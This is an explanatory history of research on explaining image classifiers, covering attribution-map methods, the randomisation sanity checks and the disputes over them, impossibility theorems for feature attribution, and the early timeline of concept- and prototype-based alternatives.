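# How research on explaining image classifiers moved from attribution maps to concepts, visualisations and prototypes after 2017

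## Image classifiers, kinds of explanation and the meaning of faithfulness

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "zebra", "acoustic guitar" or "hip fracture". Most modern ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable settings called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights on labelled example pictures until the network gets most of the labels right. Nobody writes down the rules that the network follows, and reading its millions of weights does not reveal them. Researchers who work on explaining image classifiers try to work out why a network gives the label it gives, in terms a person can follow. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, traces the urgency of the problem to 2012, when a network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in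 classifying photographs. Its success drew computer scientists to models whose internal variables nobody had designed to be readable.

In the years that followed, the usual explanation was an attribution map, or saliency map, which is a heat map that scores how much each pixel or region of a single image mattered to the output. Researchers were dissatisfied with what these maps could explain, so from about 2017 they also turned to synthetic images, concepts such as "striped", and classifiers that compare a picture with stored examples.

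### From pixels to a class

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a network called ResNet. To classify a photograph of a husky, for example, the 50-layer version receives a square crop of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers.

The first layer slides 64 filters, each a 7-by-7 pattern of weights, across the crop. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the pattern. This sliding operation is called a convolution, which gives convolutional networks their name. The filters move two pixels at a time, so each one produces a 112-by-112 grid of results. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given image. Later layers process the previous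 layer's activations in much the same way as the first layer processes pixels, and between steps the network sets negative numbers to zero.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, pictures a layer's activations as a cube. Two of its axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, meaning which filter produced the number. Researchers call a single entry in the cube a neuron or unit, and often use the same words for a whole channel. In ResNet, the grid of positions shrinks with depth from 112 a side to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, while the number of channels grows to 2,048. Early layers mostly respond to edges, later ones to shapes and parts of objects. In GoogLeNet, another convolutional classifier, the article found several channels for floppy ears, each responding to a slightly different droop and length.

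ResNet then averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 remaining positions. That leaves 2,048 numbers, and for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the last layer computes a weighted sum of them. These sums are the logits, the raw class scores, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. To turn logits into probabilities the network applies the softmax formula, in which S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes k:

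P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

If "husky" has a logit of 9, "wolf" has a logit of 7 and all other classes have much lower logits, the formula gives "husky" a probability of about 88% and "wolf" about 12%.

Researchers commonly split such a network in two. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the prediction as g(f(x)), where the backbone f turns the image x into activations and the classifier head g turns those into a class. In ResNet, the head is only the last weighted sum, and the backbone is everything before it. Developers often fit a new head to a backbone that someone else has already trained. According to the survey, most explanation research concerns the head and the activations it receives. Research on the inside of the backbone is at an earlier stage and deals mainly with its top layers.

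Many of the methods also need gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weights. An explanation can instead use the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear classifier, in which the score of an image I is w·I + b. Each pixel has one fixed weight, and the size of that weight is the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image. A single backward pass computes all 150,528 weights. To synthesise images of a class, Simonyan and colleagues raised logits rather than probabilities, because lowering the logit of "wolf" is enough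 to raise the probability of "husky".

A gradient measures the effect of a small change to the image, which can differ from the effect of removing part of it. In an example of removal from The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition*, blacking out one of nine squares of a photograph cut the classifier's confidence from 95% to 67%. The gradient at the original photograph need not predict that drop. If the logit has levelled off, making the husky's fur slightly brighter hardly changes it, so the gradient is close to zero, even though deleting the fur would lower the score considerably. Gradients with respect to activations are just as easy to compute. Multiplying an activation by its gradient gives a rough estimate of how much, for example, a floppy-ear channel contributed to "labrador", and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this estimate.

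Some classifiers are vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented this design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into patches, commonly of 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them like the words of a sentence. In each layer, every patch can use information from every other patch. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training data because, unlike a convolutional network, it does not have the image's two-dimensional layout built into every layer.

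### Post hoc or by design, local or global

A post hoc explanation is produced for a model that was trained without regard to it. A typical case is computing a gradient map for the husky photograph from a pretrained ResNet. A model is interpretable by design when its explanation is meant to be a step in its computation. The decision tree is an old example, and Bau dates the most popular algorithm for learning one to 1984. A tree tests one variable at a time, and the path to the answer is both the computation and the explanation. Emergency crews use a triage tree that they can memorise and apply within seconds.

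Decision trees are interpretable because their variables mean something to people. A tree that split on whether pixel 4,017 was brighter than 0.3 would be transparent but useless as an explanation. Image classifiers designed to be interpretable therefore tend to keep an ordinary backbone and add a readable step on top, based on named concepts or example parts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) observed in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that this approach also requires a new model, which is a drawback for anyone who already has one that works.

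Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global one covers a whole class or a whole model. Kim and colleagues give the example of attribution maps for two photographs of cats, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. Even if both maps are right about their own photographs, they don't show how much ears matter for "cat" in general. Kim and colleagues' own method gives one number for a class, such as the share of zebra photographs whose zebra logit would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of "striped". (Wan and colleagues would call this semi-local, and keep "global" for the model as a whole.) Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that a feature with great weight overall may play no part in a particular prediction, and that a feature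 can decide one prediction while hardly mattering elsewhere.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Suppose that in a training set nearly every husky stands in snow and no other dog does. A network can learn to identify huskies from the snow alone, because nothing in its training penalises this shortcut. A user asks why such a network labelled a photograph "husky" and receives a heat map that highlights the dog's face and ears but not the snow. The map is plausible, since it matches what a person would look for. However, it is unfaithful, because the network did not use the dog to choose the label. The user will wrongly expect the network to recognise a husky on a lawn and to avoid labelling a labrador in snow as a husky. A map that highlighted the snow would be faithful, but a user who did not know about the shortcut might well think the explanation method was at fault.

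The example is a variant of an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which the classifier associated snow with the other animal. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so that it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. Then they showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier. After they saw explanations of the same predictions, including one for a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This suggests that explanations can expose a shortcut, although the sample was small and 12 students had mentioned snow before seeing any explanations.

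In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of their training images and checked that the resulting models depended on it. None of the three types of post hoc explanation they tried was effective at revealing a signal that the user did not already know about, and the blur was especially hard to find. Attribution maps also tended to highlight an added signal in models that did not use it.

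Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a test in which an attribution map that highlights a dog is demonstrably wrong. They pasted objects of ten classes, including dogs, into photographs of ten types of scene, in every combination, and trained a network to name the scene. Removing the objects did not lower the network's accuracy, while greying out the scenery reduced it to chance. A map therefore gives a false positive if it scores the dog above the patch of bamboo forest the dog covers. Yang and Kim consider such errors particularly likely to mislead, because a dog is meaningful to the person looking at the map.

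### Jacovi and Goldberg's definition

The standard statement of the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness comes from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They admit that nobody has said exactly what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. For an image classifier, the safest reading of "reasoning process" is the computation that leads from the pixels to the logits.

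Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility. They make the same argument about scoring explanations against answers that people supply in advance. For example, the misleading husky map would get full marks on a benchmark that scores heat maps by their overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the dog.

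Better decisions by users are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the explanations that look more sensible, and their decisions would improve, but the highlighting would not show how the classifier works. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model itself, for instance from erasing the highlighted parts of the input and measuring how the output changes.

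Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a "grayscale" and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given use, instead of classing each explanation as faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will depart from what the model does for some inputs. A critic who searches long enough will find such an input for any method. A method may be faithful enough for some models, tasks or regions of the input space but not for others.

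In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) starts from nearly the same premise but reaches a different conclusion. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make it superfluous. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can misdescribe how the model produces them. For example, a rule that mentions race might reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history, because the three are correlated. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by design, whose explanations are faithful to what they compute.

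Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that many researchers took to be a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. Their position seems sounder for image classifiers, because the readable step is usually built on a backbone as opaque as any other.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, gives a more concrete criterion for attribution maps, which should identify every image region that substantially influences the output and no others. According to the study, inspecting a map by eye is not enough to establish that it meets this criterion. The misleading husky map fails both parts because it leaves out the snow and includes the dog. The criterion does not apply directly to explanations that name a concept or show a prototype,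 because those concern more than location.

### The families of method by date

The dates below mark the work that gave each family roughly its present form. Several have roots before 2017.

- Attribution maps, 2013: heat maps of what mattered in one image, from gradients or, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), from covering parts of it.
- Feature visualisation, 2017, with roots in 2009: images synthesised to make a chosen unit or direction respond strongly.
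- Labelled units, 2017: scores for how well a single unit matches a concept that people have marked in images.
- Concept vectors, 2017, after related work on linear probes in 2016: directions in a layer's activations that separate examples of a concept from other images.
- Extracted concepts, 2018: recurring patterns that an algorithm finds in the activations, without a person choosing them first.
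- Concept bottlenecks, 2020: classifiers that predict named concepts and then the class from those concepts alone.
- Prototypes, 2018, with a forerunner outside deep learning in 2014: classifiers that compare parts of a new image with stored examples.

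## Attribution maps and the tests that some of them failed

By 2018 developers had a dozen or more methods for computing an attribution map. Two methods applied to the same network and photograph often highlighted different pixels, and nobody had a correct map to compare them with, so people tended to choose a method by eye. That year a team at Google Brain replaced a classifier's learned weights with random numbers and found that some of the most attractive maps barely changed. Researchers still disagree about how much this experiment proves.

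### How six methods compute their maps

In the formulas below, S is the logit of the class under explanation and x_i is the i-th number in the image x. The plain gradient serves directly as the score:

E_i = ∂S/∂x_i

Each pixel therefore gets three scores, one per colour. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a review of these methods by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024). This discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether making a pixel brighter raises or lowers the logit.

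Gradient times input multiplies each score by the pixel's own value:

E_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

In a linear model, this is the amount the pixel adds to the total. A black pixel always scores 0 because its value is 0.

Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline x̄, usually an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

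E_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i [at x̄ + α(x − x̄)] dα

In practice, a program blends the baseline and the image in, for example, 20 proportions, computes the gradient for each blend and averages the results. The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass through each ReLU, the step in which a network sets negative numbers to zero. An ordinary backward pass lets the gradient through only where the ReLU's input was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires the gradient arriving from the layer above to be positive, and otherwise passes down a zero. The resulting maps are crisp, but Wang and colleagues point out that they cannot show what counted against a class. In general, they are also no longer the gradient of the function the network computes.

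SmoothGrad takes any of these methods and averages its maps over N copies of the image, each with fresh random noise g_n of standard deviation σ:

E(x) = (1/N) Σ_n E(x + g_n)

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. It gives each channel k a weight, which is the average gradient of the logit over the channel's Z positions, and then adds up the weighted channels at every position:

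α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

map_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

Here A^k_ij is the activation of channel k at position (i, j). In ResNet, the logit is a weighted sum of channel averages, so the gradient is the same at all 49 positions and equals the class's weight for channel k divided by 49. Before negative values are set to zero, the 49 numbers in the map therefore add up exactly to the logit, apart from the constant bias term. Stretching this 7-by-7 grid over the photograph involves guesswork, because the activation at each position depends on far more than the 32-by-32 square of pixels underneath it. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched grid by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

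### The methods on a function with one input

The differences between the methods are easiest to see on the function f(x) = min(1, x). *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) writes it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the form a network would use. The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1.

At x = 2 the function is flat and its gradient is 0, even though f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1. The gradient therefore violates an axiom called sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if it is the only difference between the input and the baseline and their outputs differ. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because 2 × 0 is still 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 2 and multiplies that average by the change in x. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the score is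 2 × ½ = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

Guided Backpropagation gives the wrong result on the sloping part of the function. At x = 0.5, the true gradient is 1. But the formula subtracts the ReLU, so the gradient arriving at the ReLU is −1, and Guided Backpropagation replaces this with 0.

| Method | Score at x = 0.5 | Score at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 0 |
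| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad of the gradient, σ = 0.5 (expected value) | 0.84 | 0.02 |

At x = 2, the gradient correctly describes the effect of a small change to x, and Integrated Gradients correctly describes the effect of moving x back to 0. Such disagreements vanish on a linear model, where all the methods that *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares, including Integrated Gradients, give the same result.

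### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that do not require a known correct map for comparison. Both are based on the idea that an explanation of what a network has learned must change when that learning is removed.

The weight test used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The cascading version randomised the top layer, recomputed the maps, then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued to the bottom, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. The layer-by-layer version randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged.

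They used several measures to compare the maps from before and after. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it both with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches by their brightness, contrast and pattern. A third measure compares the directions of edges.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same on every network and dataset, even with no learned weights left. The outcome for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after many blocks of weights were randomised, and the unsigned rank correlation remained high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon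 as the top layers were random. Grad-CAM did not pass on every measure either. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar as those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images and trained new networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of those images. The networks could do this only by memorising, and they did no better than chance on new images. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad maps differed greatly between the networks trained on true labels and those trained on shuffled labels, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. Many scores in the Integrated Gradients maps changed sign, but the digit was still clearly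 visible. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are randomised, it does not depend on the relation between scan and diagnosis.

They also ran three photographs through an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions without using a trained model or training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the attribution maps, most of all those from Guided Backpropagation.

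A very small network suggests why. It slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In an even patch of sky the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, while at an edge it changes, so the map outlines edges whatever the filter is. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same holds for deep networks. Methods that multiply by the input have a simpler problem. On a linear model with random weights w, the plain gradient is white noise, but Integrated Gradients gives (x − x̄) · w, which is the image multiplied by noise, and a person can still recognise the image. (The paper prints half this value, which breaks completeness, but the slip does not affect the argument.)

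### Shifted inputs and manipulated maps

Two papers from 2017 had already shown that maps could change for the wrong reasons. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues altered the numerical scale of the input. Their principle is that a map should respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the model does, as summarised in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023).

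Suppose someone adds 1 to every input of min(1, x) and corrects for this inside the function, which becomes min(1, z − 1) with z = x + 1. The function behaves as before. At x = 0.5, where z = 1.5, the output is still 0.5 and the gradient is still 1. But gradient times input rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and so does Integrated Gradients if the baseline stays at 0. If the baseline also moves to 1, Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 again. A network can correct for such a shift by changing the biases in its first layer, so attributions may depend on a preprocessing choice that doesn't affect any prediction.

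Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered the photographs instead. Their changes were too small for a person to notice and left the predicted label the same, but produced a very different map. Both maps may still be correct, each for its own part of the network's function. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and a tiny step from one piece to the next can change the gradient abruptly while the logit hardly moves. But someone who reads the map as an explanation of the photograph, rather than of how the network responds to tiny changes in its pixel values, will be misled.

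### The dispute over the randomisation tests

Objections to the weight test began before the main paper was out. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that networks with random and with learned weights gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, defending Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. Nearly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives all of these a score of exactly 0, whatever the weights are. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between unsigned maps. If two random vectors are zero in the same half of their entries and positive elsewhere, their rank correlation exceeds 0.8.

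When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, which is what multiplying a digit by two sets of random numbers would give. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. They did not conclude that the maps were trustworthy, and they agreed that viewers see the maps as pictures rather than as correlations. A later section describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues on how people read such maps. The main paper reported both signed and unsigned results, which is why it reached a mixed conclusion about Integrated Gradients.

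Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the failures on the choice of task. An MNIST digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight it. A correct map for a random network may highlight it too, because an untrained convolutional network already responds to strokes and edges. The two maps then look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the tester compares. They suspect that ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object, cause the same problem.

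So they designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network had to differ from that for a random one. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. In another, they placed a rectangle or a circle beside the digit and trained one network to name the digit and a second to identify the added shape. In a third, they paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and only one photograph of each pair determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed every test. For the espresso, its map for the trained network covered only the cup, while its map for the random network covered both photographs.

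These results are example images without similarity scores, but they do show that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights. It is still not useful on Inception v3, where it gave the same map for a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld instead conclude that if the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass a careful version of the test, the test is too weak to help choose between them.

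Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how these checks measure the similarity between two maps. SSIM contains the covariance of the maps, which is zero on average when they are unrelated noise. A method that returned new random noise for every network would therefore score almost perfectly while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain the plain gradient's good result.

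Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should survive partial randomisation to some extent. If the lower layers do not respond to the lake behind a fish, the output cannot depend on the lake, whatever the upper layers are, so the lake should stay dark in the maps from before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. For a single neuron, they prove that if two groups of activations are equally large and every activation in one is at least ten times as strong as any in the other, the weaker group outweighs the stronger with a probability of at most about 3%. ResNet also has skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising a single layer of a 34-layer ResNet left the 1,000 logits strongly correlated with their old values, so the explanation would not be expected to change much.

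This is a strong argument against ranking methods by how fast their maps change as layers are randomised from the top down. It is a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps for Inception v3 stayed the same after every layer had been randomised. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect. They began their study because Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) beat the plain gradient in tests that blur the highest-scoring regions. LRP passes a prediction's score back through the layers by fixed rules. Binder and several co-authors had introduced it, so here too the critics had an interest in how their own method was judged.

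Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that a method gains less from being noisy. Under this version gradient-based methods did worse, and the gap between the best and worst methods narrowed slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on the network VGG-16. The other version drops the comparison of maps. It fully randomises the network and measures how much the map's entropy, a measure of disorder, rises as a share of its original value:

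score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

This score puts Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten passed the yes-or-no test, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. An obvious weakness of the repaired test is that in some settings it scored Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a variant of LRP slightly below a purely random map. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests for consistency on a scale from 0 to 1. The original averaged between 0.52 and 0.69 depending on the setting, and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74.

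Whether a method passes also depends on the network. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the weight test on three object detectors, which are networks that locate and label objects, and rated the changes by eye. All four methods they tried, including two variants of Guided Backpropagation, got the same high score on EfficientDet-D0. This is partly because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and computes the plain gradient. On the older Faster R-CNN, the two Guided Backpropagation variants scored 1 point, compared with 5 for Integrated Gradients. A statement that a method "passed" or "failed" is incomplete unless it names the network, the task and the similarity measure.

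### Newer methods

Many papers that propose an attribution method now include a randomisation test, and most report that their method passes. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of HiT, a vision transformer built to be interpretable patch by patch, changed greatly when its weights were randomised. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows its maps breaking down as more layers are randomised, though its only evidence is a set of pictures. The result in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) is less clear, because its maps kept an SSIM of roughly 0.45 to 0.56 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised. This similarity counts against the maps by the standard of 2018, but Binder and colleagues would expect some similarity when all the lower layers are intact.

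The criticism has changed how some researchers test attribution maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' results. It reports similarity at full randomisation, using unsigned rank correlation and a comparison of edges. But noise can also lower a rank correlation, so the change solves only part of the problem.

Whether an attribution map passes a randomisation test still depends on the similarity measure, as it did in 2018. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer with built-in maps. After full randomisation, the rank correlation of the patches with the original maps was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values. For example,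 two patches with scores of 5 and 6 have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the same patches scored 6 and 5, although the ranking is reversed. Integrated Gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. Two other methods stayed near 1, including RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect. Their rankings also got worse, and the paper treats their good results on other tests with caution.

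*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a given task. In *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, Cui and Fan (2026) analyse the formula of GAE, a popular method for transformers, instead of relying on such tests. For each layer, GAE takes the table of how strongly every patch draws on every other and weights it by its positive gradients. It then multiplies the tables of all layers together. Because GAE relies on gradients at a single point, it violates sensitivity, as the plain gradient does for min(1, x) at x = 2. Cui and Fan add that Integrated Gradients is not an easy substitute, because the tables are computed from the patches' activations and so cannot be varied along a path on their own.

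### The impossibility theorems

Integrated Gradients solves the problem of the flat function by evaluating the model at points all the way from the image to the baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this has a drawback for users who want to know how a model behaves near one input, such as whether the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray affect the predicted probability of disease.

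The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

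The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that interests the user, as a black baseline normally does. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

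Under these assumptions, suppose that a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x by looking at the feature's score. Let specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then for every possible decision rule,

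specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which ignores the model, already achieves equality.

When a function has only one input, completeness forces that input's score to be f(x) − f(baseline), whatever the function does around x. With a baseline of 0 and x = 2, for example, three functions can have the same score but different gradients at x. The function min(1, x) is flat there, with a gradient of 0, while x/2 rises with a gradient of ½. A third function climbs from 0 at the baseline to 2 at x = 1 and then descends as 3 − x, so its gradient at x = 2 is −1. All three equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so Integrated Gradients gives each of them a score of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that any score can go with any local behaviour. They also show that the plain gradient reliably indicates local behaviour if the neighbourhood is small enough.

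The theorem concerns the least favourable networks, and real networks may not be among them. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a family of very simple functions, ax^n − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. Even for these, a complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of three image datasets, varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and used attribution scores to predict whether the output would rise and whether it was unusually sensitive. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (the method of Ribeiro and colleagues) all performed close to chance, although the last three sometimes did much better on simple tabular data. The image result therefore covers more methods than the theorem, but it concerns single pixels in small networks, and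 few people use heat maps to study one pixel.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable, because equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. Its worked examples are mostly decision-tree ensembles and linear models, but neighbouring pixels in images are also strongly correlated.

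Neither result makes it impossible to learn how a network behaves. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from an attribution score without knowing more about the model, and it leaves open the direct route of changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose that the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and that the user wants to detect an effect of size ε somewhere within a distance δ. With n random trials, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with probability

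1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With L = 1, an effect of 1% and changes of up to 5%, five trials on one pixel give a 92% chance of detection. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a watermark of ten pixels with a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, and a ResNet input has 50,176 pixels.

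## The reasons researchers gave for the change

TCAV and ProtoPNet, two alternatives to attribution maps, were both introduced before the main paper on the randomisation tests appeared in October 2018. The dates therefore do not fit the explanation that researchers looked for something better because attribution maps had failed those tests. Kim and colleagues posted the first version of TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method for measuring how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a class, in November 2017. *This looks like that* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of an image with stored examples, in June 2018.

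Criticism of attribution maps did play a part, though. Been Kim and Justin Gilmer of Google Brain, a research group at Google, co-wrote the papers on both TCAV and the randomisation tests. The November 2017 version of TCAV listed two criticisms from that autumn in its references: work on manipulated photographs by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, and work on shifted inputs by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, including Kim and Adebayo. The version published in summer 2018 cited an early version of the randomisation tests, which Adebayo and colleagues had presented at a workshop that spring.

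Kim was also still working on attribution maps in June 2017, when she and two TCAV co-authors, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, helped to invent SmoothGrad, which makes the maps less noisy. That February, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) had asked researchers to define interpretability and test for it in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

| Date | Work | Kim an author? |
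|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Doshi-Velez and Kim's call for definitions and tests | Yes |
| June 2017 | SmoothGrad | Yes |
| October 2017 | Manipulated photographs | No |
| November 2017 | Shifted inputs | Yes |
| November 2017 | TCAV, first version | Yes |
| Spring 2018 | Randomisation tests, workshop version | Yes |
| June 2018 | ProtoPNet | No |
| October 2018 | Randomisation tests, main paper | Yes |
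| November 2018 | Rudin's case for interpretable models | No |

At Google Brain, then, researchers were improving attribution maps, testing them and building an alternative at much the same time.

### Definitions and evidence

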